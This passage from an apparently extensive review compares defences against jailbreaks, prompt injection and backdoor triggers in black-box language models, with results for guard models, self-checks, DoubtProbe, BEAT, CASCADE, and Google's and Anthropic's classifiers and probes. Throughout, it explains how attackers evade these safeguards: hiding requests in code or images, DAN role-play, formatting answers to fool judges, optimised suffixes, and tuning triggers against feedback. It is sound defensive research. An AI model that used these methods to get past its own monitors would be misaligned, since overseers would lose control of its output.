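AlcaTRAz, by Reš and colleagues, changes each prompt once, according to a fixed rule, and sends it to the protected model once, which avoids the extra processing that multiple copies require. The rule inserts punctuation before, after or around words at chosen points in the prompt. In the researchers' example, "How to make a bomb?" becomes "!!! How to [make" a bomb/;~?".

The researchers used genetic programming to learn where to put the punctuation and which marks to use. They started with 50 random rules and tested each on 230 prompts, made from ten harmful cybersecurity requests, each alone and with each of 22 kinds of jailbreak. A language model scored the answers from 0 (no useful answer) to 10 (full compliance). Over 105 generations, the best rules were the most likely to survive, exchange parts and undergo small random changes. The search took about 1.2 million model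 answers, but using the finished rule requires no extra calls.

Reš and colleagues tested the rule on 33 open-weight models with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, but on no commercial models. A deployer could use AlcaTRAz with a commercial API, but its effect there is unknown.

| Measure | No defence | AlcaTRAz |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on harmful prompts | 6.65 | 4.48 |
| Harmful prompts with a score of 8 to 10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
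| Harmful prompts with a score of 0 to 2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Average score on harmless questions | 8.62 | 8.35 |

AlcaTRAz roughly halved the share of seriously harmful answers, but more than a quarter of attack prompts still produced one. It did well against some readable attacks, cutting the median score from 9 to 3 for one that disguises the request with citations. It did poorly against suffixes found by random search, where the median was still 8.

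Not all the low scores are refusals, because the judge also gives low scores to confused or irrelevant answers. The same judge guided the search and scored the final tests, so the rule may be partly tuned to how that judge scores. In a few cases the punctuation had the opposite effect, and a model that had refused the original prompt answered the altered one.

The harmless prompts were short Quora questions, which usually still make sense with stray punctuation. Stray punctuation often breaks a computer program, though, since one added bracket may stop it from running. The search didn't test rules on harmless prompts and relied on a limit on added text to keep those prompts readable.

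Reš and colleagues did not compare the learned rule with the same amount of randomly placed punctuation, so it is unclear how much the search contributed. They also did not test adaptive attacks. Because the rule is fixed, an attacker who learned it could apply it to every candidate prompt on an open model and keep only those that still worked. SmoothLLM and Disrupt-and-Rectify change each prompt differently every time, so an attacker has to find a prompt that survives many possible changes.

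## How do text classifiers and self-checks protect a black-box model?

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM can stop an attack without detecting it. Other text-only defences check whether a request or an answer is harmful, which perplexity can't measure. A deployer can use the protected model or another model for this check.

### Added instructions

The cheapest approach is to add text to the prompt. A self-reminder places the user's message inside a system prompt with instructions to avoid harmful answers. In-context defence puts a few examples of refused requests before the message, because the model tends to continue a pattern. Goal prioritisation adds an instruction to put safety above helpfulness. None of these methods requires an extra call, but an API customer pays for the added tokens with every message.

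Yin and colleagues tested all three on the open model Qwen2.5-72B with nine sets of harmful prompts. The harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval and from OR-Bench, a set of acceptable requests that look suspicious. The table shows averages.

| Added instruction | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | – |
| In-context defence | 20.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
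| Self-reminder (better of two versions) | 9.7% | 1.1% | 22% |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.0% | 5.4% | 18% |

Instructions that stopped more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Their effect on response time is less predictable. Luo and Han found that a self-reminder shortened Llama-3.1-8B's average response time by half a second, perhaps because the answers were shorter.

On GPT-3.5, a few sentences added to the prompt stopped one suffix attack about as well as a perplexity filter did. In tests by Luo and Han, the attack's success rate fell from 94 per cent to 3 per cent with a self-reminder and 1 per cent with in-context defence. On Vicuna, the self-reminder reduced it only from 93 to 59 per cent, while the filter still stopped nearly all of these attacks. An added instruction, unlike a filter, works only if the protected model follows it.

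Some researchers have used automated search to find defensive strings, much as GCG finds attack suffixes. Two such strings reduced attack success by only about 2 per cent on average in the same tests, and one lowered the quality of normal answers by 16 per cent. The strings may have been too closely tuned to other models or attacks.

### Self-checks

A model can also check its own answers, a method called self-examination. The protected model drafts an answer and is then prompted in a second call to judge whether the draft is harmful. If so, the deployer withholds it. Checking the answer can be easier than checking the prompt, because a harmful request hidden in a cipher or a story may still produce plain instructions. But as Wang and colleagues point out, output checks can add more delay because they have to wait for the answer. The deployer also can't show the user the answer word by word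 as the model writes it.

SelfDefend avoids much of this delay by having a second copy of the model, or a different model, check the prompt while the protected model answers it. The "direct" version looks for harmful content in the prompt. The "intent" version first summarises what the user wants and then checks whether that is harmful. Either version takes one extra call.

With Qwen2.5-72B in both roles, the direct version reduced average attack success from 23.7 to 14.5 per cent, and the intent version reduced it to 8.7 per cent. The direct version wrongly refused 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts and added 2 per cent to the response time, while the intent version wrongly refused 3.5 per cent and added 7 per cent. Summarising the intent helped most against JailbreakBench's random-search prompts, which succeeded 47 per cent of the time with the direct version and 4 per cent with the intent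 version.

Neither version did much against DAN prompts, role-play scripts that tell the model to act as a character with no restrictions. These succeeded 43 per cent of the time with no defence and 37 per cent with the intent version. A copy of the protected model probably shares many of its weaknesses, so a script that misleads one may mislead the other. Using a different model for the check might reduce this risk.

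### Guard models and moderation endpoints

A guard model is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that labels unsafe text and assigns it to a category of harm. It can classify a prompt alone or with its answer. WildGuard predicts whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Prompt Guard is a much smaller model that classifies only the prompt.

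Some newer guards, including GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard, write out their reasoning before they decide. *DARWIN* (2026) also tests Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian 4.1 and Nemotron Safety Guard. *Reflect-Guard* (2026) argues that existing classifiers still don't explicitly reason about whether a user is trying to deceive the model. GuardReasoner comes close, but it reasons about the possible harms of a text.

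A deployer can run an open guard model in front of any commercial API, just as it can run a separate scoring model for perplexity. Alternatively, the deployer can send a prompt or an answer to a moderation endpoint and receive a judgement. The deployer needs no hardware for this because the provider runs the classifier. The provider also decides what to train the classifier to detect, so its categories may not match the deployer's rules.

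The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early study in which a moderation endpoint and two other external safeguards reduced jailbreak success only slightly. Current guard models do considerably better. In tests by Luo and Han, WildGuard cut attack success by an average of 80 per cent when it checked prompts, and Llama Guard 3 cut it by 67 per cent when it checked answers. They lowered the quality of normal answers by 9.6 and 4.1 per cent respectively. Checking answers with OpenAI's moderation endpoint lowered quality by 16.6 per cent, more than any other output guard, so Luo and Han left it out of their attack tests.

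Each guard adds one call per check. An input guard can save money by blocking a prompt before the protected model answers it, but an output guard can catch harmful answers to prompts that looked harmless. On a fast graphics processor, Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together added no measurable delay as input guards. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard added 0.13 seconds as output guards. Adding GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, raised the delay to 1.85 seconds.

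Published false positive rates for guard models are hard to reconcile. Yin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 led to refusals on 83 per cent of AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama Guard 4 on 10 per cent. But Luo and Han measured a quality loss of only 4.1 per cent on AlpacaEval with Llama Guard 3, which would be impossible if it had blocked most of the answers. Yin and colleagues also report that SmoothLLM refused 95 per cent of AlpacaEval prompts, far more than earlier tests on ordinary tasks suggest. Their implementations of these defences may have been faulty, which would make their own method, DoubtProbe, look better by comparison.

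### How much of the refusing does the guard do?

The attack success rate of a guarded system depends on both the guard and the protected model, which refuses some of the prompts that the guard lets through. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two kinds of refusal by counting how often the guard's fixed refusal message appeared. They put WildGuard in front of two open models and sent each model sets of 100 harmful requests, disguised as code-completion tasks or formal logic. The guard blocked 28 to 30 requests per set, and the models refused another 34 to 44.

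In another version of the test, the researchers gave the guard the undisguised request while the protected model still received the disguised one, and the guard blocked 98 out of 100. A deployed guard has no access to the undisguised request, so an evaluation that supplies it can make the guard look more than three times as effective as it is. Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing tools supply it by default because they store only one version of each prompt.

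Text-only guards are also easy to bypass if the protected model accepts images. When Zhang and colleagues turned 100 plainly worded harmful requests into images of text, the number WildGuard blocked fell from 100 to none, and the number Llama Guard 3 blocked fell from 81 to none. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads both images and text, blocked 99 in each format. A perplexity filter that scores only text would also miss requests sent as images.

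### DoubtProbe

DoubtProbe, published in June 2026, both checks the prompt's meaning and tests whether the prompt survives being summarised. Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any text but sees only the final result, and that the defender sees only the prompt.

The system sends each message to the protected model and to DoubtProbe at the same time. It holds the answer until DoubtProbe returns a result, then releases or discards it. A deployer can therefore use DoubtProbe with any model that accepts and returns text, but pays for at least part of every discarded answer.

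The structural check takes three calls to a language model. The first turns the prompt into an outline that lists the type of task, the user's stated goal and each block of text, code or data, with a short preview of each block. The outline also notes any instructions for decoding or assembling text. The second call receives only this outline and rewrites the prompt from it. The third compares the new prompt with the original and blocks the message if important content, constraints or steps are missing from the new version.

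Comparing a prompt with a version rebuilt from its outline can expose a request that an attacker has hidden in the details. In one example, an attacker stored a harmful request in pieces inside an unfinished Python program. The outline recorded three blocks of code, and the rebuilt prompt asked for help completing them but left out most of their contents. The defence detected the missing content and blocked the message without working out the hidden request.

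A fourth call, the semantic audit, checks whether the original prompt seeks practical help with wrongdoing and looks for signs that the rebuilt prompt has made a harmful goal sound harmless. DoubtProbe blocks the message if either the structural check or the semantic audit flags it. The table shows how much each check contributes when Qwen2.5-72B is both the protected model and the checker. CodeAttack includes the unfinished Python programs.

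| Test | No defence | Structural check only | Semantic audit only | Full DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, nine sets | 23.7% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.9% |

The structural check is best at catching requests hidden in code, and the semantic audit at catching PAIR's fluent prompts. DAN prompts remain a problem because summarising often leaves them intact and they don't always contain an openly harmful request. One failure in the study was a fluent request for fiction containing details of how to evade the law.

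In a test on just ten prompts, Yin and colleagues found that DoubtProbe added 5 per cent to the response time, since most of its work took place while Qwen was writing its answer. The semantic audit also reads the rebuilt prompt, so it can't start until the first two calls have finished. With a faster protected model or shorter answers, users might have to wait for DoubtProbe.

The fixed attack prompts were not written to defeat DoubtProbe. Three automated attacks that could revise their prompts against it succeeded on 4, 10 and 22 per cent of 100 harmful requests, with AutoDAN achieving the highest rate. When Llama-3.1-70B replaced Qwen in both roles, DoubtProbe gave similar protection against the fixed prompts and cut average attack success from 38.7 to 4.4 per cent, but the share of harmless prompts refused rose to 4.6 per cent.

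Yin and colleagues did not protect a commercial model in these tests, so it is unclear how well an open checker would predict such a model's answers. They also did not report results for ordinary programming work. Outlining a long file pasted in by a programmer could remove as much detail as outlining an attack does, and the structural check might then block a harmless request.

### *Probe Before You Talk*

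A backdoored model can behave safely until a message contains a secret trigger, so a deployer may not discover the backdoor by asking harmful questions. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BEAT, a defence that uses the model's API to look for triggers that switch off the model's refusals. An attacker with such a trigger can ask for anything harmful, so the model's answers contain no fixed sentence for a detector such as ConfGuard to find.

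BEAT uses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model normally refuses. It places the probe in front of the user's message and sends both to the model. If the message contains the trigger, the model usually stops refusing the probe. Messages without the trigger, harmful or not, have little effect on the refusal.

The model's answers vary, so BEAT collects ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe with the message, keeping only the first ten words of each. A small open model turns each opening into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then pairs each opening from one set with an opening from the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. If this average exceeds a threshold, BEAT flags the message.

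For example, suppose two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a helpful answer are 0.8 apart. If the message makes the model answer the probe in eight of ten attempts, the average distance is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.66. If the model refuses every time, the average is 0.1. The average distance approximates the change in the model's output probabilities without access to them.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on GPT-3.5-turbo after fine-tuning the model on 150 examples, 50 of which contained a trigger. They tried three kinds of trigger and two sets of harmful requests. BEAT detected every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. At the same false positive rate, ONION, run with GPT-2, detected between 0 and 87 per cent. ONION's results were identical for all three models in this part of the study because it does not use the protected model.

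BEAT was slightly less reliable when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a word or phrase. A randomly chosen triggered prompt then scored higher than an untriggered one 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent on average in the main tests. Using three probes raised this to 96.5 per cent. BEAT also worked well against jailbreaks that use the same suffix or template for many requests, since these can make the model answer the probe too. A jailbreak written for a single request might not do this.

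The deployer can store the model's answers to the probe alone, but still needs ten short answers from the model for each new message. BEAT is also harder to use on a commercial API because it sends a harmful request with every message, even harmless ones, and Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that repeatedly break their rules. A deployer would probably need the provider's permission before using BEAT on a live service. It is easier to use with a smaller host, or to check a fine-tuned model before release.

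### Do combinations beat the best single defence?

CASCADE, the September 2026 comparison by Luo and Han, tested whether several defences work better together. The researchers chose five strong attacks of different kinds from 19 candidates. They ruled out the defences that most damaged normal answers, including the perplexity filter, and tested the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, first alone and then in combination.

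The defences in CASCADE act at three stages. A perplexity filter, WildGuard and Prompt Guard 2 check the prompt, self-reminders and in-context defence change the prompt, and Llama Guard 3 checks the answer. CASCADE did not include self-examination or SelfDefend, so it can't show how self-checks compare with guard models.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-3.5. The balanced combination checks the prompt with Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI guard, and checks the answer with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The strict combination also adds a self-reminder to the prompt and uses GuardReasoner on the answer.

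| Defence | Suffix found by search | Template with random-search suffix | Ban on refusal phrases | Request hidden in a longer task | Request rewritten by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Self-reminder | 3 | 96 | 69 | 98 | 94 |
| In-context defence | 1 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 |
| WildGuard on the prompt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 26 | 72 |
| Llama Guard 3 on the answer | 17 | 4 | 3 | 97 | 41 |
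| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 57 |
| Balanced combination | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Strict combination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Combinations of defences worked better than single ones. The best single defence, running WildGuard on the prompt, reduced attack success by an average of 79.9 per cent across the two models and lowered the quality of normal answers by 9.6 per cent. The balanced combination reduced attack success by 94.6 per cent and lowered quality by 7.8 per cent. The strict combination reduced attack success by 97.4 per cent and lowered quality by 9.2 per cent.

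The improvement requires more hardware. WildGuard has seven billion parameters. The guards in the balanced combination have 35 billion in total and add about half a second per answer, while those in the strict combination have 43 billion and add 2.2 seconds. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together have only seven billion parameters and still reduce attack success by 86.7 per cent, so this pair may suit a deployer with one modest graphics processor.

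Adding another layer doesn't help against every attack. On GPT-3.5, rewritten requests succeeded 1 per cent of the time against the strict combination's guards without the self-reminder, and 7 per cent with it. The reminder reduced the success of requests hidden in a longer task from 15 to 6 per cent. Some of this could be chance, but Luo and Han also warn that changing the prompt may affect how well a guard judges the conversation.

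The combinations also worked on newer models. With no defence, the template with a random-search suffix succeeded on 74 per cent of requests on GPT-5.4-mini, and requests rewritten by another model succeeded on 52 per cent. With the strict combination, none of the five attacks succeeded on any of the 200 requests. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only hiding the request in a longer task still worked, and its success rate fell from 99.5 per cent to 16.5 per cent.

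Luo and Han chose attacks for their strength against undefended models, and none of the attacks adapted to the defences. Their automated judge agreed with human judges on only 90 per cent of a sample of answers from defended models, so small differences between combinations are unreliable. The gap between the combinations and the best single defence is large enough to matter.

### Attacks on the judge

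A model that reads text for its meaning can be misled by that text. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, where the only behaviour forbidden to GPT-3.5-turbo was giving detailed help with making a bomb. They protected the model with five classifiers, including two versions of Llama Guard 2 and a prompted GPT-4o. They lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak, then measured the share of harmless AlpacaEval prompts it would also refuse. They counted a classifier as broken if that share exceeded 5 per cent.

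All five classifiers handled a collection of existing jailbreaks without any false refusals. The researchers then broke all five with prompts that made GPT-3.5-turbo format its answer in a way that misled the classifier. The GPT-4o classifier had withstood every earlier attack in the study, but to catch these answers it would have had to refuse every harmless prompt. A more capable judge may be more vulnerable to this method because it is better at following instructions hidden in the text it judges.

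Another attack searched for a suffix that made the classifier label harmful answers as harmless, then got the protected model to add that suffix to its answer. The attack broke all four classifiers the researchers tested. A classifier that checks answers can therefore be attacked with the same kind of optimised string that GCG uses against the protected model.

These attackers had unusually good access because they could see the classifier's instructions and the probabilities of its most likely outputs, which a deployer can hide by showing users only the final answer. Hiding them protects an open guard model less, because attackers can download the model, just as they can an open scoring model.

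A deployer can also make the judge harder to manipulate. Wang, Hughes and colleagues built another classifier on GPT-4o that receives the conversation in capital letters, between random markers that an attacker can't predict. It has to fill in a fixed checklist, and the system blocks the answer if the checklist has the wrong format. This version withstood the formatting attack and the suffix search, but one of 321 existing jailbreaks got past it. By their measure, that single miss counts as total failure because the classifier has no threshold to adjust.

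Using several guards should also help, because an attacker has to get past all of them and still get a harmful answer from the protected model. CASCADE supports this for attacks that were not designed to beat the guards. Up to 22 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded against DoubtProbe, which suggests that a determined attacker would still get through a combination of guards some of the time.

### Refusing harmless requests

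Defences that judge meaning also produce false alarms. DoubtProbe refused 2.2 per cent of AlpacaEval prompts. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them attacks, that rate would produce about 22,000 false alarms. Even if DoubtProbe caught every attack, only about one in 23 flagged prompts would be an attack. That is better than the 2023 perplexity filter's one in 64, but DoubtProbe would still wrongly block too many customers for some services.

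A defence's measured effect on harmless prompts also depends heavily on the type of prompt tested. On GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han's strict combination refused 7.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are meant to sound harmful, but slightly improved the measured quality of ordinary answers. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard refused only 1.2 per cent of XSTest but lowered ordinary answer quality by 6.3 per cent. A deployer using only one of these tests could choose the wrong defence.

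Luo and Han reply that the refused XSTest prompts were extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. A shop's customer-service assistant could probably refuse such questions without annoying many people. A service for doctors or security researchers would receive far more legitimate questions that sound dangerous, so it would need to test the guards on its own users' requests.

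## What can the provider do that its customers cannot?

A commercial model is a black box to its customers but not to its provider. OpenAI returns no token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, yet it has to compute them to generate each token. A provider can score a prompt with the same model that answers it, read the model's activations and retrain the model when a defence fails.

### Google's perplexity tests on Gemini

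*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, which Google DeepMind published in May 2025, reports tests of a perplexity filter on the company's own models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model retrieves while working for someone else. In the first tests, a user asked Gemini 1.5 to summarise an email containing a trigger, which is text designed to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker.

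The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation could not dilute the trigger's effect on the score. The researchers used three attacks. Beam Search adds a string of random-looking tokens to an instruction, much as GCG does, while Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write triggers in ordinary prose.

With a threshold that flagged at most 1 per cent of harmless emails, the filter caught 75 per cent of Beam Search triggers on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 69 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the Actor Critic or TAP triggers on either model.

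The researchers also tried several window lengths and got the best results with 20 tokens. That version caught 81 per cent of Beam Search triggers with no false alarms, and 90.5 per cent when it flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless emails. These percentages probably come from a small number of triggers, since the unrounded figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 68.75 per cent, would fit 11 out of 16.

Ordinary emails are also a fairly easy test. The researchers warned that code, web addresses and mathematics might cause many false alarms, but they did not give separate error rates for such text. They also warned that a single threshold and window might not suit every topic.

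A later test on Gemini 2.0 hid the trigger in a calendar invitation. The table shows the success rate of each attack's best trigger, with the filter set to flag 1 per cent of harmless text.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Perplexity filter, attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

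The Beam Search and Gemini 1.5 tests measure different things, although the Beam Search result looks much worse. A filter that catches three triggers out of four still fails if the attacker sends the fourth. An attacker can test triggers in advance and send the best one to many people.

Adapting the attack to the filter made Beam Search and TAP less successful. The researchers suspect that the filter gave the search a poor signal. This does little to help a defender, because the attacker can use the unadapted trigger instead.

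Two defences that need only text did far better. A warning placed after the retrieved material held the best adaptive attack to a 10.8 per cent success rate. A second model, given the user's request and Gemini's proposed action but not the retrieved material, held it to 3 per cent. A deployer could use either defence with a closed model.

Google also retrained the model on successful attacks paired with safe responses. On Gemini 2.5, with no other defence, the success rate of Beam Search, the one attack that the perplexity filter could detect, fell from 74.8 to 4.2 per cent in the email test and from 98.6 per cent to 0 in the calendar test. TAP, a fluent attack that the filter could not detect, still succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time in the email test and 94.6 per cent in the calendar test.

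### What self-perplexity costs a provider

The Gemini researchers think a well-built filter might need no extra computation. They are nearly right, because the provider's only extra work is to run the model's final layer at every position in the prompt instead of just the last.

A provider running a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model could score every token in a prompt by adding roughly 2 per cent to the computation for reading it. Scoring uses the model's final layer, whose 4,096 × 32,000 weights (about 131 million) make up about 2 per cent of the model. A deployer has to run a whole second model to get a similar score.

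### Anthropic's classifiers

The safeguards that providers say they use in production mostly look for harmful content rather than improbable text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's system, in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its model, Claude, may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and made the model refuse an additional 0.38 per cent of 5,000 sampled ordinary conversations.

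Attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. For example, they got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used 50 per cent more compute than the pair.

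Cunningham and colleagues then reduce the computation with a linear probe, which only the provider can run on a closed model. The probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a harm score. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. They estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

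The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes its answer, averaging over recent tokens so that one odd token can't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The next table compares four versions of the system. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

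| System | Cost relative to old pair | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers found too few serious jailbreaks to show that the final system is safer than the two earlier versions, and the tests also differed in the model being protected and the rewards offered to testers.

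The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent when it judged a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment". Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the original system's 0.38 per cent. But in the newer comparison, the old pair refused only 0.073 per cent, and two of the other versions refused less than the final one. Even so, 0.05 per cent is 500 refusals per million prompts, whereas the 2023 perplexity filter's false positive rate would produce about 62,900 false alarms. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's system covers only a few subjects.

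Broader safeguards interrupt users more often. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one fires, a less capable model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model sooner. An update in August cut these interruptions by about 85 per cent.

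A provider can also respond to a new attack for all its customers at once. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked, in over 99 per cent of cases, a jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

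### Google's activation probes

Google has put activation probes into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying research on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

Simple probes had the same weakness as whole-prompt perplexity filters. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because harmless text diluted the signal. To solve this, the researchers selected a probe similar to a windowed filter, which calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

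| Error | Linear probe, whole prompt | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each prompt. Sending Flash only the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent of prompts, gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

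Attacks rewritten as stories remain a serious problem for the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they give no refusal rates from live traffic, so the 0.7 per cent in the table may not be what Gemini's users experience.

### No reported perplexity filter in production

No provider appears to have reported using a perplexity filter in production. Google describes classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a quick classifier to identify sensitive topics and a more compute-intensive one to examine them. Providers don't publish all their safeguards, so one may still run a perplexity filter.

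A provider might reasonably choose not to run a perplexity filter. The published jailbreaks in Google's probe tests included suffixes like those from GCG, and the windowed probe missed only 2.4 per cent of the whole set. A provider that can read activations can therefore catch many of the same attacks as a perplexity filter, plus some fluent ones, with similarly little compute. The filter might still help against suffixes that the probe misses, but the Gemini tests suggest that retraining has made such suffixes less effective.

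### What could a provider safely share?

If a provider gave deployers one perplexity score per prompt, it would have to make the score coarse, because an exact score would reveal the token probabilities the provider meant to hide.

The four-token text from the first example has a perplexity of 4, so its total probability is 1/4⁴, or 1/256. Its first three tokens also have a perplexity of 4, so their total probability is 1/4³, or 1/64. Dividing 1/256 by 1/64 gives 1/4, the probability of the fourth token. In the same way, two requests, one for each perplexity, are enough to find the probability of any token in any context.

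A provider could instead report only whether the perplexity is normal, high or very high. An attacker could still add text until a prompt was just below a boundary, then see which extra tokens pushed it over. This would take many more requests and give much less precise information, and the provider could make the attack even harder by limiting requests.

Some services already return a simple verdict. Google Cloud sells Model Armor, which screens prompts for injections and jailbreaks and works with models from any company. Anthropic tells users whenever a classifier has switched them from Fable 5 to a weaker model, so an attacker also learns that a prompt has failed. Both signals indicate suspected misuse, so neither would replace a perplexity score.

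### Tuning a prompt against the score

Even a yes-or-no verdict from the provider would help an attacker tune a prompt. The adaptive attack on the bigram filter required only a check of whether each change kept the prompt below the threshold, which such a verdict would provide.

A small experiment in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* shows that an attacker can use simple feedback to improve a trigger. The researchers started with a weak trigger, randomly removed vowels and changed capital letters, and kept whichever version worked most often. After 100 rounds, the trigger's success rate on prompts not used in the search had risen from 4 to 32 per cent.

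Attackers do not always benefit from more detailed feedback. Actor Critic used the log probabilities of a harmful and a harmless response to guide its search, but the researchers found that these poorly predicted whether a trigger would work. TAP, which needs only the model's answers, generally required fewer queries. Withholding a coarse score would therefore not stop attackers from refining fluent prompts, which a perplexity filter would miss.

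A coarse score would be more useful to an attacker refining a gibberish suffix. The deployer could hide it from the application's users, but the attacker could open an API account and request scores directly. The provider would then have a record of the attempts. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

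An attacker can download an open scoring model and practise on it unnoticed. If the score came from the closed model's own probabilities instead, the attacker would have to make at least the final adjustments through the provider's API, where the provider could notice hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt.
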